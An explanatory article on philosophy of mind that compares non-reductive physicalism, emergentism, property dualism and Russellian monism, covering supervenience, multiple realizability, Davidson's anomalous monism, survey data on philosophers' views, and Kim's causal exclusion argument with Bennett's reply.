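# Non-reductive physicalism, emergentism and property dualism: naturalist alternatives to reductive materialism

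## What do the three positions say, and what makes them naturalist?

Non-reductive physicalism, emergentism and property dualism are three positions on the mind-body problem, the problem of how thoughts, feelings and sensations relate to the brain and the rest of the physical world. None of them includes a soul. Their proponents accept that the mind depends on the brain but, unlike reductive physicalists, deny that mental properties are identical to physical properties. They disagree with one another on other questions, including whether the mind is physical at all.

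### A burnt hand

A cook picks up a hot pan. Nerve endings in the skin fire, signals travel up the arm to the spinal cord and brain, and a moment later the cook is holding the hand under cold water. A physiologist could describe every step of this. The burn also hurts, and there is something it is like to feel it. Philosophers call the properties that make up what it is like to be in a conscious state *qualia*, or phenomenal properties. Chalmers (2002) uses the word only in this sense in *Consciousness and its Place in Nature*, and leaves open what qualia turn out to be.

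The cook also has thoughts, for example that the pan was hot. That thought is about the pan. Philosophers call this aboutness *intentionality*, which has nothing special to do with doing things on purpose. A printed sentence can also be about a pan, but Mørch (2023) points out in *Non-physicalist Theories of Consciousness* that this seems to be so only because conscious beings have decided what the marks stand for. A thought does not seem to need anyone else to give it a subject. Any account of the mind therefore has to accommodate the pain, the aboutness, and the fact that the cook went to the tap because it hurt.

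Physicalism is the thesis that everything is physical, or at least nothing over and above the physical. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Physicalism* (2001), Otto Neurath and Rudolf Carnap introduced the word into philosophy in the 1930s. Their thesis is often read as a claim about language, that every statement means the same as some statement about physical things. Few philosophers now use the word that way, and most treat it as a synonym for the older word "materialism".

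Reductive physicalists make the strongest claim about the cook's pain, in two main forms. Identity theorists hold that the pain is a particular physical process. Their stock example, a simplified one, is the firing of C-fibres, a type of nerve fibre. On this view, the pain and the firing are one thing with two names, so there is no connection between them to explain, and the pain causes the cook to go to the tap in whatever way the firing does.

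Functionalists define pain by its causes and effects. Very roughly, pain is whatever state alerts a creature to possible bodily damage and makes it try to avoid that damage. In people, the firing of C-fibres may play this role. In an insect, if insects feel pain, some other organic process would play it, and Mørch notes that on this account a robot that replicated our functions could be in pain too. The physical process that plays the role on a given occasion *realizes* the pain. Functionalism is reductive when its defenders add that nothing about the pain remains to be explained once we know which mechanism plays the role. But if physically different states can all be pain, as in the insect and robot examples, then pain is hard to identify with any one of them. This argument from *multiple realizability* has led many functionalists to non-reductive physicalism.

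### Substances, properties and supervenience

A substance here is a thing that has properties, such as a cook, a pan, or a soul if souls exist. A property is a way that a thing is, and many different things can share one. The Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dualism in the Philosophy of Mind* gives being in pain and weighing 150 pounds as examples. In the seventeenth century, René Descartes held that there are two kinds of substance, matter and immaterial thinking things. On many versions of that view, as Zimmerman (2005) explains in *Dualism in the Philosophy of Mind*, a person simply is a soul. A property dualist needs only one kind of substance, which Vintiadis, in *Property Dualism*, describes as material substance with two essentially different kinds of property. On this view, a cook in pain is a physical organism, and the pain is a further fact about the cook, beyond weight, chemistry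 and nerve firings.

The modern dispute is therefore about properties. Token physicalism is the view that every particular object, event or process is physical, which a property dualist can accept. Type physicalism is the view that every property is identical with some physical property. This excludes dualism, but it seems too strong. The Stanford Encyclopedia gives the example of the United States Court of Appeals for the Seventh Circuit, which has legal power over lower courts. It is hard to believe that this power is identical with any physical property, or that its existence refutes physicalism.

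Philosophers looked for a looser relation and for many years settled on *supervenience*. One set of properties, A, supervenes on another, B, when there can be no difference in A without a difference in B. David Lewis's example was a picture made of dots, which may be symmetrical or cluttered. Two pictures with exactly the same dots in the same places cannot differ in symmetry or clutter. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Emergent Properties* gives a more exact version, which Jaegwon Kim formulated in 1984. On this version, if the cook has a mental property M, then the cook has some physical property P, and necessarily anything that has P has M.

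"Necessarily" has two senses here. Something is *metaphysically* necessary if it holds in every possible world, whatever that world's laws of nature. For example, anything square must take up some space. Something is *nomologically* necessary if it holds in every world that has our laws. A stone dropped near the ground must fall, but only because gravity works as it does. Almost everyone in the debate accepts that an exact physical copy of the cook, in a world with our laws, would be in pain. They disagree about whether the copy would have to be in pain even if the laws were different. Physicalists say it would, because on the usual formulation physicalism is true of our world only if every physical duplicate of our world is a duplicate in all respects. Chalmers thinks that *zombies*, which are physical duplicates of conscious beings but have no experience, probably cannot exist under our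 laws of nature but could have existed in a very different sort of universe.

Someone can pass this duplicate test without being a physicalist. In an example from the philosopher Kit Fine, any world that matches ours as regards Socrates also matches it as regards the set whose only member is Socrates, yet a set is a very different sort of thing from a man. A dualist could likewise say that pain is a separate, non-physical property that brain states bring with them in every possible world. The usual reply is to concede that supervenience is too weak to define physicalism and to require a closer relation as well, such as realization.

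### Two questions

The easiest way to tell the three positions apart is to ask whether, on each, a physical duplicate of our world must contain minds, and whether mental properties have powers that physical properties lack.

Non-reductive physicalists hold that the cook's pain is distinct from the nerve firing but wholly realized by it, so any world with all the same physical facts contains the same pain. They also hold that this particular pain has no causal powers beyond those of its physical realizer. Emergence theorists call much the same arrangement *weak* emergence. Its defenders claim that higher-level patterns have a distinctive causal role but add no fundamentally new powers to those of their physical basis.

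Emergentism about the mind, as a rival to physicalism, is a claim of *strong* emergence. Its classic statement is *The Mind and Its Place in Nature* (1925), by the British philosopher C. D. Broad. Broad held that some wholes have properties that nobody could deduce, even in theory, from complete knowledge of the parts in isolation or in other arrangements. The parts and their arrangement still completely determine these properties, but through special laws that Broad called "unique and ultimate". A physical duplicate of our world without those laws could lack minds. Most strong emergentists add that the new properties have new causal powers, which act "downwardly" on the structures that gave rise to them. The cook's pain would then affect the cook's neurons in ways that no law about neurons alone could predict. On some accounts, the new properties bring no new causal powers.

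Property dualists also deny that a physical duplicate must contain minds. They think a psychophysical law, a basic law of nature that links physical states to experiences, ties the cook's pain to the cook's brain. They disagree about pain's causal powers. Interactionists think pain has physical effects of its own. Epiphenomenalists think the brain produces pain but pain has no physical effects. Others accept overdetermination, on which the pain and the nerve firing are each a sufficient cause of the same movement.

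Russellian monism, named after Bertrand Russell, belongs beside these three because its defenders respond to the same objections to materialism. They hold that physics describes only what matter does, and that matter must also have an intrinsic nature, which is experience or something that gives rise to experience. Mørch, who also calls the view dual-aspect monism, classes it as non-physicalist.

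| Position | Must a physical duplicate of our world contain minds? | Do mental properties have powers that physics lacks? |
|---|---|---|
| Non-reductive physicalism | Yes, in every possible world | No |
| Emergentism (strong) | No, only where the laws of emergence also hold | Usually yes; on some accounts only new qualities |
| Property dualism | No, only where the psychophysical laws also hold | Interactionists: yes. Epiphenomenalists: no |
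| Russellian monism | Yes if the duplicate copies the intrinsic nature of matter; no if it copies only what matter does | No; experience underlies the powers that physics describes |

Non-reductive physicalism is a form of materialism, so its defenders can escape only the objections specific to the reductive kind. They can answer the objection that pain cannot be C-fibre firing because creatures without C-fibres feel pain. But the objection that the physical facts do not settle whether anyone feels anything applies equally to them and to identity theorists, since both hold that the physical facts do settle it. Chalmers, who is interested mainly in this second objection, uses "reductive" broadly enough to cover any view on which consciousness is a physical process, however many ways there are to realize it. Much of what other philosophers call non-reductive physicalism is reductive in this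 sense.

Emergentism and property dualism are much harder to separate. Someone who thinks that the cook's pain is a new property that no physical fact necessitates is already a property dualist, because they believe that one organism has two basic kinds of property. Emergentists add that such properties arise only in complex systems, and usually that they have causal powers. A property dualist who thinks that pain has no effects, or that even electrons have some simple form of experience, is not an emergentist of the usual sort. The view about electrons is a form of panpsychism, and *From cacophony to hierarchy* (2026), a paper on assessing consciousness in AI, notes that panpsychism can take the form of property dualism or of Russellian monism.

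Writers also use the labels inconsistently. Vintiadis remarks that people sometimes associate property dualism with non-reductive physicalism, and some writers count emergentism as a variety of non-reductive physicalism. Whether an author thinks physical duplicates must also be mental duplicates is a better guide to their position than the label they use.

### Two senses of naturalism

In a weak sense, a naturalist believes that only the natural world exists, that general laws order it, and that it contains no gods or souls. All four positions fit this description. Chalmers argues that if physical accounts cannot explain consciousness, and if what they cannot explain is not physical, then "the natural world contains more than the physical world". The extra part is still natural, since a psychophysical law linking nerve firings to pain would be a general, impersonal regularity, no more supernatural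 than a law about electric charge.

Many philosophers set a stricter standard by adding the *causal closure* of the physical, the principle that every physical effect that has a cause has a sufficient physical cause. Mørch lists closure among the main reasons why physicalism dominates. Closure alone does not exclude additional causes, since an effect could have both a sufficient physical cause and a mental one. Non-reductive physicalists accept closure, and Russellian monists usually do. Epiphenomenalists and believers in overdetermination can accept it too. Interactionist property dualists have to reject it, as do emergentists who believe in new powers over matter. Whether these last two groups count as naturalists depends on the sense of the word.

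Closure and physicalism also both depend on what "physical" means, and Mørch traces a well-known difficulty in defining it to the philosopher Carl Hempel. If the physical is whatever today's physics describes, physicalism is probably false, because today's physics is incomplete and in places wrong. If it is whatever a finished physics will describe, physicalism is nearly empty, because nobody knows what a finished physics will contain. It might include experience alongside electric charge, and property dualism would then count as physicalism. To avoid this, Mørch's working definition says the physical is what a completed physics would describe, provided that it is roughly continuous with today's and does not treat consciousness, or some simpler forerunner of it, as fundamental. On that definition, emergentists and property dualists are not physicalists, whatever physicists discover.

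### How many people hold these views?

The figures in PhilPapers' *Survey Results* come from 1,785 academic philosophers who took part in 2020 in a survey by PhilPapers, an online index of philosophical writing. Of the 1,733 who answered the question on mind, 51.9% accepted or leaned toward physicalism and 32.1% non-physicalism, while 16.6% gave some other answer. A more specialized question about consciousness drew 1,020 answers:

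| View of consciousness | Accept or lean toward |
|---|---|
| Functionalism | 33.0% |
| Dualism | 22.0% |
| Identity theory | 13.3% |
| Panpsychism | 7.5% |
| Eliminativism (there is no consciousness) | 4.5% |
| Other | 29.1% |

Respondents could choose more than one view, so the figures add up to more than 100%. PhilPapers offered neither non-reductive physicalism nor emergentism as an answer. Non-reductive physicalists may be among the functionalists, and emergentists could be among the dualists or under "other", so the figures don't measure support for either view.

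The survey also asked about zombies, a question close to the one about physical duplicates. Of 1,610 philosophers, 24.4% thought zombies metaphysically possible, 36.5% conceivable but not possible, and 16.4% inconceivable. So a little over half thought zombies impossible, about the same share as accepted physicalism. Yet 62.4% of the 998 who answered a further question said that there is a "hard problem" of consciousness, Chalmers's name for the problem of why physical processes come with experience at all. Unless these groups of respondents were very different, quite a few physicalists must also think there is a hard problem.

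The reductive view is more popular among neuroscientists. *Divergent philosophical commitments in neuroscience* (Navarro-Peña, Arrondo and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey in which 2,657 researchers rated statements of five positions without seeing the technical names. About 64% agreed with reductive physicalism, 43% with non-reductive physicalism, 41% with dual-aspect monism, 37% with dualism and 35% with functionalism. The response rate was only 1.39%, and people who already cared about the question were probably more likely to reply.

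The wording also does not clearly separate the positions discussed here. The statement for non-reductive physicalism was that a human being is "a unitary reality" whose mental activity is "not entirely reducible" to the nervous system, which an emergentist or a property dualist could also accept. The first two percentages add up to more than 100, so some respondents must have agreed both that mental activity is reducible to the brain and that it is not entirely reducible to the nervous system. The results are therefore better evidence of respondents' sympathies than of worked-out positions.

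In *Lay Perspectives on the Physical and Nonphysical Nature of Consciousness* (2025), lay participants answered the same questions about consciousness and digestion. They generally treated digestion as physical but were much less settled about whether consciousness is.

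## How can the mind be physical without being reducible to physics?

Non-reductive physicalists need a reason to think that pain is not identical with any physical property, and an explanation of how it can still be physical. For the first, most argue that creatures with very different bodies can be in pain. The philosopher Donald Davidson gave a different reason, based on laws of nature. Explaining how pain can still be physical has proved harder, and philosophers have proposed several explanations.

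### Pain in an octopus

Putnam (1975), in *The nature of mental states*, first published in 1967 under another title, argues that anyone who thinks pain is a brain state must find one physical-chemical state that every creature in pain is in, and that no creature incapable of pain could be in. Mammals, reptiles and molluscs must all be able to get into this state, since Putnam takes it that octopuses, which are molluscs, certainly feel pain. The match must also hold as a matter of natural law, so it must cover any extraterrestrial animals that feel pain. Putnam grants that such a state could exist, because octopuses and mammals evolved very similar eyes from different kinds of cells, and perhaps evolution always arrives at the same physical basis for pain too. But the brain-state theory requires a single physical basis for every other mental state as well. If hunger has one physical basis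 in a mammal and another in an octopus, the theory fails.

Putnam's own hypothesis is that pain is a functional state, which an organism is in because of how its sensory inputs, internal states and behaviour are connected. We count an animal as thirsty only if it seems to be seeking water and stops when it has had enough, so any two thirsty animals share at least a rough functional organization. Their similar behaviour is much weaker evidence that they also share a chemistry. Putnam notes that his hypothesis is compatible with dualism, since a body and a soul together could have the right organization. A functionalist who wants to be a physicalist has to add that physical states fill all the functional roles.

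The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Multiple Realizability* puts the argument in this form:

1. Distinct physical kinds can realize the same mental kind, at least in some cases.
2. If distinct physical kinds can realize a mental kind, it is not identical with any one of them.
3. So at least some mental kinds are not identical with any one physical kind.

This argument is valid, and the word "can" makes the first premise easier to defend. If pain is C-fibre firing, nothing could have one without the other, so the mere possibility of a silicon creature in pain would refute the identity. An identity theorist can reply that such a creature would not be in pain, however much it behaved as if it were.

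Fodor (1974), in *Special Sciences*, extended the argument to every science above basic physics. Reducing such a science, in the sense Fodor attacks, requires bridge laws, which pair each kind of thing in its laws with a kind of thing in the laws of physics. Gresham's law in economics is roughly that bad money drives out good. Every monetary exchange is a physical event, but some involve strings of wampum, some dollar bills and some a signature on a cheque. A physical description covering every possible form of money would be "wildly disjunctive", in Fodor's phrase. It would be a long list of alternatives with nothing interesting in common, and so would not appear in a law of physics. Fodor expects psychological kinds to be physically varied in the same way, especially if machines could have psychological states. The argument is compatible with token physicalism, since each particular pain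 could still be a physical event.

### One pain or several?

David Lewis answered Putnam in 1969 by comparing pain to a winning lottery number. There is only one winning number, but it can be 61 one week and 03 the next, because a winning number is always the number for a particular week. In the same way, Lewis thought, pain can be C-fibre firing in humans and something else in molluscs. Temperature also varies in this way, yet its reduction to physics is a textbook success. In a gas, temperature is the mean kinetic energy of the molecules. In a solid, whose molecules can only vibrate in place, it is a different quantity, and even a vacuum can have a temperature.

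On Lewis's account, the cook with the burnt hand and the octopus still share a property, since each is in some state that plays the pain role in creatures of its kind. Non-reductive functionalists say this shared property is pain, whereas Lewis says pain is whichever state plays the role. To that extent, they disagree only about which property the word "pain" names.

Kim (1992), in *Multiple Realization and the Metaphysics of Reduction*, argues that the shared property is not fit for science. He compares it to jade, which turned out to be two minerals, jadeite and nephrite, with different molecular structures. If we discovered that all the green jade anyone had examined was jadeite, we would have excellent evidence that jadeite is green but none about nephrite, so "jade is green" would no longer be well confirmed, even though every sample fitted it. Kim thinks generalizations about pain are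 in the same position. If we have established that sharp pains at random intervals make people anxious, this is true because of how human brains are wired, and we should not expect it to hold of Martians whose brains are wired differently.

Kim argues that if the list of physical states that realize pain is too mixed to be a scientific kind, as Fodor claims, then pain is not one either, because it occurs exactly when something on the list does. Defining pain as "the property of having some property that plays the pain role" does not avoid the problem. If only three properties play that role, then having one of them is the same as having the first or the second or the third. Kim concludes that there can be a science of human pain and a science of reptile pain, but no single science of pain, which threatens the independent psychology that Fodor wanted to protect.

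McClamrock's *Emergence Unscathed* rejects this conclusion, and Yoo's *New Hope for Non-Reductive Physicalism* uses an example from the philosopher of physics Robert Batterman that bears on the Martian case. For small swings, a pendulum's period is proportional to the square root of its rod's length, whatever the colour, mass or material of the bob. Physics can show why the colour and most details of the material make no difference, so we can safely extend the law to a pendulum made of something new. Physically different systems can therefore share a regularity for reasons that physics explains. A full answer to Kim would also need a similar explanation of why the differences between human and Martian brains don't matter to pain, which Yoo does not provide.

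Lewis and Kim's reply also faces a problem if realizers vary a great deal. The philosopher Terence Horgan suggested that a single person's brain might realize the same belief in different ways, even at one time. We would then have to identify the belief with one physical state in this person now and another in the same person tomorrow, and such narrow identities would be of little use to science. The philosopher John Bickle answers that temperature can be realized in many ways too, since indefinitely many arrangements of the molecules in one volume of gas give the same temperature.

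Critics have questioned whether multiple realization is common in actual animals. William Bechtel and Jennifer Mundale argued in 1999 that philosophers describe mental states in less detail than brain states, which guarantees a mismatch. Neuroscientists study human vision by experimenting on macaques, which would make little sense if the two species saw by different mechanisms. Lawrence Shapiro adds that not every physical difference is relevant. A steel corkscrew and an aluminium one pull corks in the same way, so they do not count as different realizations. If two mechanisms do work in different ways, Shapiro says, few interesting laws will be true of both.

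The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science gives two cases that show how hard it is to settle whether different physical structures can realize the same mental state. Humans remember using the hippocampus and bees using structures called mushroom bodies, which looks like a clear example of multiple realization. In the other case, scientists redirected the optic nerves of some ferrets to the auditory cortex, and the animals could still see to some extent. Skeptics reply that they saw much worse than normal ferrets and that their auditory cortex developed some of the anatomy of a visual cortex. Most philosophers of mind still accept the anti-reductionist conclusion.

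### Davidson's anomalous monism

Davidson's argument, which he published in 1970, does not depend on octopuses or on any other discovery about brains. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Anomalous Monism* singles out its *a priori* character as what distinguishes it from other non-reductive views. It rests on three principles:

- **Interaction:** some mental events cause physical events, or physical events cause them.
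- **Cause and law:** where one event causes another, a strict law, one without exceptions, covers the two.
- **Anomalism:** there are no strict laws linking mental events, described as mental, to physical events.

These seem to conflict. The cook's wish to cool the burnt hand caused the cook's legs to move, so a strict law must cover the wish and the movement, yet there are no strict laws about wishes and movements. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Anomalous Monism* explains that the claims are consistent because the cause-and-law principle requires a strict law but not one in any particular vocabulary. Since the law can't mention the wish as a wish, the wish must have another description under which the law applies to it. Davidson thought that only physics has strict laws, so this description must be physical. An event with a physical description is a physical event, so the wish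 is one. The same reasoning applies to every mental event that has a physical cause or effect. No mental property has turned out to be identical with a physical property, so this is a monism about events but not about properties.

One can reject any of the three principles. Epiphenomenalists, as the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Donald Davidson* observes, would deny that mental events cause physical ones. The most distinctive principle is anomalism, which Davidson defended by pointing to how we understand people. When we work out what the cook believes and wants, we try to fit the beliefs and desires together rationally, and we revise our view of any of them if the whole makes no sense. No such requirement applies when we describe neurons. Davidson inferred that mental and physical predicates "are not made for one another" and that no strict laws can connect them. *The Other Explanatory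 Gap* argues that this inference fails. Even if we have different standards for describing minds and brains, that shows at most that we could not understand why a law connecting them held, not that no such law exists.

The most common objection to anomalous monism is that it makes mental properties causally irrelevant. On Davidson's view a mental event can be a cause because, in the words of a paper also called *Anomalous Monism*, it is "potentially describable in physical terms". But then only its physical properties seem to affect what it causes. Ernest Sosa gives the example of a loud gunshot that kills someone. The shot caused the death, but its loudness was irrelevant, because a silenced shot would also have killed the victim. Likewise, the fact that the cook's wish was a wish might be irrelevant to the movement of the cook's legs.

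Davidson replied in the 1990s that causation is a relation between events, however we describe them. On this view, it is a mistake to ask whether the wish moved the legs by virtue of being mental or by virtue of being physical. He added that mental properties do make a difference, because two events cannot differ mentally without also differing physically, and physical differences affect what events cause. Few critics were satisfied. When we ask what killed a shooting victim, we can see that the speed of the bullet mattered and the loudness of the shot did not. And the dependence Davidson describes would hold even if only physical properties had effects and mental properties merely accompanied them.

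Tiehen, in *How Counterpart Theory Saves Nonreductive Physicalism*, thinks the objection to Davidson is fair but that a non-reductive physicalist can avoid it by taking causes to be *tropes*. A trope is a particular instance of a property, such as the redness of this tomato. The cook's pain is then identical with some neural trope, and pain in general is the class of all such tropes, in humans, octopuses and anything else. Tiehen argues that a trope has its effects because of what it is, which also explains why it belongs to the class, and not because it belongs to the class. He accepts that pain as a type is then a disjunction of physical types, as Kim said, but denies that such a disjunction must itself be a physical type.

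### Why supervenience is not enough

The claim that every mental event is a physical event does not entail that physically similar creatures must be mentally similar. Davidson therefore also claimed that the mental supervenes on the physical. Howell (2009), in *Emergentism and supervenience physicalism*, credits him with bringing this idea into the mind-body debate.

Emergentists and property dualists can also accept nomological supervenience. Kim came to think that supervenience could not define physicalism, because it follows from emergentism as well as from the view that physical properties realize mental ones.

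An obvious remedy is to require metaphysical supervenience, which emergentists normally deny. The metaphysician Jessica Wilson has argued that this may not work. Some philosophers think that the laws of nature could not have been different, because a property such as negative charge would not be that property if it had different effects. If they are right, and the laws by which minds emerge are also necessary, then emergent properties would also meet this requirement. Howell disagrees, because he thinks that a brain state is not purely physical if producing a fundamentally new mental property is part of its nature. He imagines "schmairs", which are just like chairs except that a zombie who sits in one becomes conscious. A world with schmairs is not wholly physical, even though schmairs are not themselves conscious.

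This makes metaphysical supervenience a reasonable test of whether a view is physicalist, if we are strict about what counts as part of the physical base. But the test doesn't explain why supervenience holds when it does. Howell reports this complaint from both Horgan and Kim, and accepts it as far as it goes. Horgan wanted what he called *superdupervenience*, which is supervenience that can be explained in a way a physicalist can accept. Philosophers have looked for a closer relation between mind and brain largely to meet this demand.

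### Five closer relations

**Functional realization.** Endicott (2005) points out in *Multiple Realizability* that "realization" has several technical senses. In the functionalist's sense, C-fibre firing realizes the cook's pain because it plays the pain role in the cook. This meets Horgan's demand. The physical facts, including the laws of physics, settle what causes what, and so settle whether anything in the cook plays the role. No further law is needed to add the pain. But the explanation covers only what belongs to the role. Someone who thinks the feeling of pain is more than its causes and effects will say that the physical facts settle how the cook behaves but not how the burn feels.

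Red is a determinable and scarlet is one of its determinates, a more specific way of being red. Nothing can be scarlet without being red, and no law of nature is needed to connect the two. Stephen Yablo proposed that pain is related to C-fibre firing in the same way. He imagines a pigeon that pecks at anything red, including a scarlet triangle. The triangle's redness explains the pecking well, and we don't think of redness and scarlet as competing causes. The comparison matters to the exclusion argument because it shows how a mental property could be distinct from its physical basis without competing with it. But scarlet and crimson differ in hue, brightness and saturation, the respects in which red things can differ in colour, while pains differ in how intense or how throbbing they are. As Eric Funkhouser has argued about realization in general, different realizers need not differ in any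 such respect. A human neural state and an octopus one could realize equally intense, equally throbbing pains, so they don't seem to be two determinates of pain.

**A subset of causal powers.** Sydney Shoemaker and Jessica Wilson identify properties by their causal powers, meaning what they enable their owners to do. Suppose that C-fibre firing gives the cook powers *a*, *b*, *c* and *d*, and a different state gives an octopus *a*, *b*, *e* and *f*. If pain is the property that confers just *a* and *b*, then it is distinct from both physical states, both realize it, and it adds no power that they lack. This explains multiple realizability. Critics object that a part does not usually depend on the whole it belongs to, so if the powers of pain are only part of the powers of C-fibre firing, it is unclear why pain should depend on the firing rather than the reverse. The view also assumes that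 a property's powers determine which property it is, and a philosopher who thinks that pain is essentially a feeling has no reason to accept this. Tiehen argues instead that a particular pain has more causal powers than its physical realizer.

If a sculptor squashes a clay statue, the lump survives but the statue does not. Many philosophers conclude that the clay constitutes the statue but is not identical with it. Derk Pereboom, among others, says that a particular neural event likewise constitutes a particular pain without being identical with it. That very pain could perhaps have had a different neural basis, but the neural event could not have been a different neural event. Constitution explains how two things can share a place and a history yet differ in what could have happened to them.

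Lewis objected that if a plastic dishpan and the piece of plastic it is made of were two things, each weighing two pounds, they should weigh four pounds together. The plastic seems to account for all the weight, so the dishpan seems to add nothing. Tiehen avoids this problem by holding that constitution is identity, so there is only one two-pound object. He relies on Lewis's *counterpart theory*, on which a thing could have been otherwise if something sufficiently similar to it in another possible world is otherwise. What could have happened to the cook's pain then depends on whether we compare it with other things in mental or physical respects, but the pain and its neural basis are still one thing. Tiehen can therefore no longer use the differences between a pain and its neural basis to show that they are distinct.

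Philosophers such as Kit Fine and Jonathan Schaffer use "grounding" for the relation we report when we say that one fact holds in virtue of another. Unlike supervenience, grounding has a direction. Socrates and the set that contains only him supervene on each other, but the set exists because Socrates does, not the other way round. A physicalist can then say that the cook is in pain in virtue of the cook's physical state, and that every other fact is either physical or grounded in physical facts. This leaves room for mental properties to be distinct from physical ones.

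Wilson objects that appeals to grounding are too unspecific. If someone tells us only that pain is grounded in the brain, we still don't know whether it is identical with a neural state, has a subset of that state's powers or stands in some other relation to it. We can also ask why C-fibre firing grounds pain rather than an itch. A functional definition of pain would answer this, but then the explanation comes from the definition, not from the grounding claim. If there is no answer, the link between the firing and the pain is a basic fact about the world, and it is hard to see how it differs from a property dualist's psychophysical law, except that it holds in every possible world.

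## If the brain is enough to cause an action, what does the mind contribute?

Non-reductive physicalists hold that the cook's pain is distinct from the nerve firing that realizes it. But if the firing was enough to send the cook to the tap, the pain seems to have contributed nothing. Norman Malcolm raised a version of this worry in 1968, and Kim developed it over several decades into the causal exclusion argument. Kim concluded that a mental property can have physical effects only if it is identical with a physical property. Most replies come from philosophers who want to maintain that the pain is distinct from the firing and still has effects.

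### Kim's argument

Let M be the cook's pain and M* the wish for cold water that follows it. P and P* are the neural states that realize M and M*, respectively.

1. Mental causation: M causes M*.
2. Supervenience: M* has a physical basis, P*, which is enough for M*.
3. Downward causation: so M can cause M* only by causing P*.
4. Closure: P* has a sufficient physical cause. Take this to be P.
5. Distinctness: M is not identical with P.
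6. Exclusion: if an effect has a sufficient cause, nothing else occurring at the same time causes it too, unless the effect is overdetermined.
7. No overdetermination: P* is not overdetermined.
8. So M does not cause P*, and therefore does not cause M*.

The conclusion contradicts the first premise, so at least one of the premises must be false.

The inference to downward causation is the least obvious step. Once P* occurs, the wish occurs, whatever happened a moment before. So if the pain helped produce the wish, it must have done so by helping produce P*, just as a painter who wants a more symmetrical picture has to move some paint. Campbell (2015), in *Does Same-Level Causation Entail Downward Causation?*, denies that the pain's causing the wish is in tension with P*'s guaranteeing it. Many other critics do not challenge this step.

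In *Exclusion Again*, Bennett (2007) warns against replacing closure with the stronger claim that physical events have only physical causes, which would make the exclusion premise unnecessary.

Yablo, in *The Seven Habits of Highly Effective Thinkers*, illustrates exclusion with a scene from a Ray Bradbury novel. A twelve-year-old boy stands in his grandparents' cupola at dawn and gives the town orders. Windows light up, the courthouse clock booms and the sun rises. The clock booms when he commands it but not because he does, since its cogwheels already guaranteed that it would. Yablo then points out that when the boy decides to point at the sky and his finger moves, events in his nervous system already guaranteed the movement. By the same reasoning, his decision had no more effect on his finger than his order had on the clock.

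An event can be overdetermined, meaning that it has more than one sufficient cause, as when two members of a firing squad hit the victim at the same moment and either bullet would have killed. But it would be very strange if every human action were like this, with one cause in the brain and an independent one in the mind always occurring together.

Most positions on the mind can be described by the premise their holders give up:

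| Premise | Who rejects it |
|---|---|
| Mental causation | Epiphenomenalists |
| Closure | Interactionist property dualists, and emergentists who believe in new powers over matter |
| Distinctness | Reductive physicalists, for whom M and P are a single cause |
| Exclusion | Most non-reductive physicalists |
| No overdetermination | Dualists who accept two sufficient causes for every action, as Eugene Mills proposed in 1996 |

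Kim gave up distinctness for only some mental states. He thought we could define beliefs and desires by their causes and effects, then identify them with whatever neural states play those roles. He didn't think this would work for qualia, and Closer To Truth's *Kim's Supervenience* quotes him as saying that "if functional reduction doesn't work for qualia, nothing will". His solution therefore saves the causal role of the cook's wish, but not the causal role of how the burn feels.

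It is also unclear whether Kim's target was the position most non-reductive physicalists hold. Bennett quotes a 2005 passage in which Kim sets aside the idea that the mental supervenes on the physical with metaphysical necessity, because that is "essentially a reductionist view". Most people who call themselves non-reductive physicalists believe this. If the supervenience holds only as a matter of natural law, the view Kim is attacking is closer to emergentism or property dualism. Bennett therefore distinguishes using the argument to defend physicalism against dualism from using it to defend reductive physicalism against the non-reductive kind, and thinks it works much better for the first purpose. *Explaining Causal Closure*, however, argues that reductive physicalists are committed to an explanation of closure that prevents them from using a causal argument against dualism at all.

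### Would biology and geology lose their causes too?

The exclusion argument does not depend on M being mental. Erosion is multiply realizable, and whenever a river erodes its banks, some underlying physical process is enough to cause the results. If the argument shows that pain has no effects, it should show the same for erosion. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Mental Causation* (2003) reports that Fodor, Lynne Rudder Baker and others find this encouraging. We are more confident that erosion shapes valleys than of any philosophical premise about exclusion, so one of the argument's premises is probably false.

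That is a good reason to think the argument fails, but it doesn't show where the mistake is. Kim asked how a higher-level property could have effects when its realizer is already enough to cause them, and a geologist's confidence that erosion has effects doesn't answer that question.

Kim also tried to show that the argument does not spread in this way. A ten-kilogram rock can break a window that none of its molecules could break alone, so large things have causal powers that their parts lack. Pain and C-fibre firing are both properties of the whole organism, so in Kim's view the competition between them does not pass causal power down from organisms to molecules. Kim thought that many properties in biology and geology are reducible. If a gene is whatever passes on inherited traits, and stretches of DNA do that, then genes are stretches of DNA and there are no rival causes.

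Ned Block pressed the objection further in 2003. Nobody knows whether matter has a lowest level. If it has none, and if the properties at each level lose their causal powers to the level below, then nothing has any causal powers. Kim replied that identities prevent this loss. If being water just is being made of certain molecules in a certain arrangement, water has no separate powers to lose. But this reply works only where there are identities, and Fodor argued that most sciences don't have them. The debate continues. Holubenko, in a 2024 article, treats Block's objections as a set that can be assessed without first settling what qualia are or what "physical" means.

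### Two shooters and one pain

Bennett rejects exclusion. On her view, two distinct sufficient causes do not always overdetermine their effect, and whether they do depends on how closely they are related. She thinks that non-reductive physicalists cannot simply announce this. They have to say why the pain and the firing are unlike two bullets, and she offers a test. The pain and the firing overdetermine the cook's movement only if both of these sentences are true, and true in a way that is not trivial:

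- If the pain had occurred without the firing, the cook would still have moved.
- If the firing had occurred without the pain, the cook would still have moved.

The test gives the right results in ordinary cases. With two accurate shooters, both sentences are true, because either shot alone would have killed the victim. If two people carry a sofa that neither could lift alone, both sentences are false, so the two people are joint causes. If only one of the two events was a cause, only one sentence is true.

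A sentence of the form "if A had happened, B would have happened" is trivially true when A is impossible. On David Lewis's standard account, such a sentence is true when, among the possible worlds where A happens, B happens in those most like ours. If A happens in no possible world, the sentence counts as true whatever B is, and philosophers call it vacuous. "If this tile had been square without taking up any space, it would have been blue" is vacuously true, and so is the same sentence with "green".

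If P necessitates M, as physicalists believe, then P cannot occur without M. The second sentence on Bennett's list is therefore vacuous, so the movement is not overdetermined, and the pain and the firing can both be causes.

Bennett points out that C-fibres firing on their own do not guarantee pain, because they could fire in a petri dish. Only a much larger state, including how the fibres are wired to everything else, guarantees pain. If a sufficient cause has to include all of this, the second sentence is vacuous, as before. If the firing counts as sufficient merely because it was enough in the circumstances, it could have occurred without pain, so the second sentence is not vacuous. But Bennett thinks it is then false, because the background that makes the firing painful also lets it move a hand. Fibres firing in a dish would not have made anyone go to the tap. Either way, the physicalist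 avoids overdetermination.

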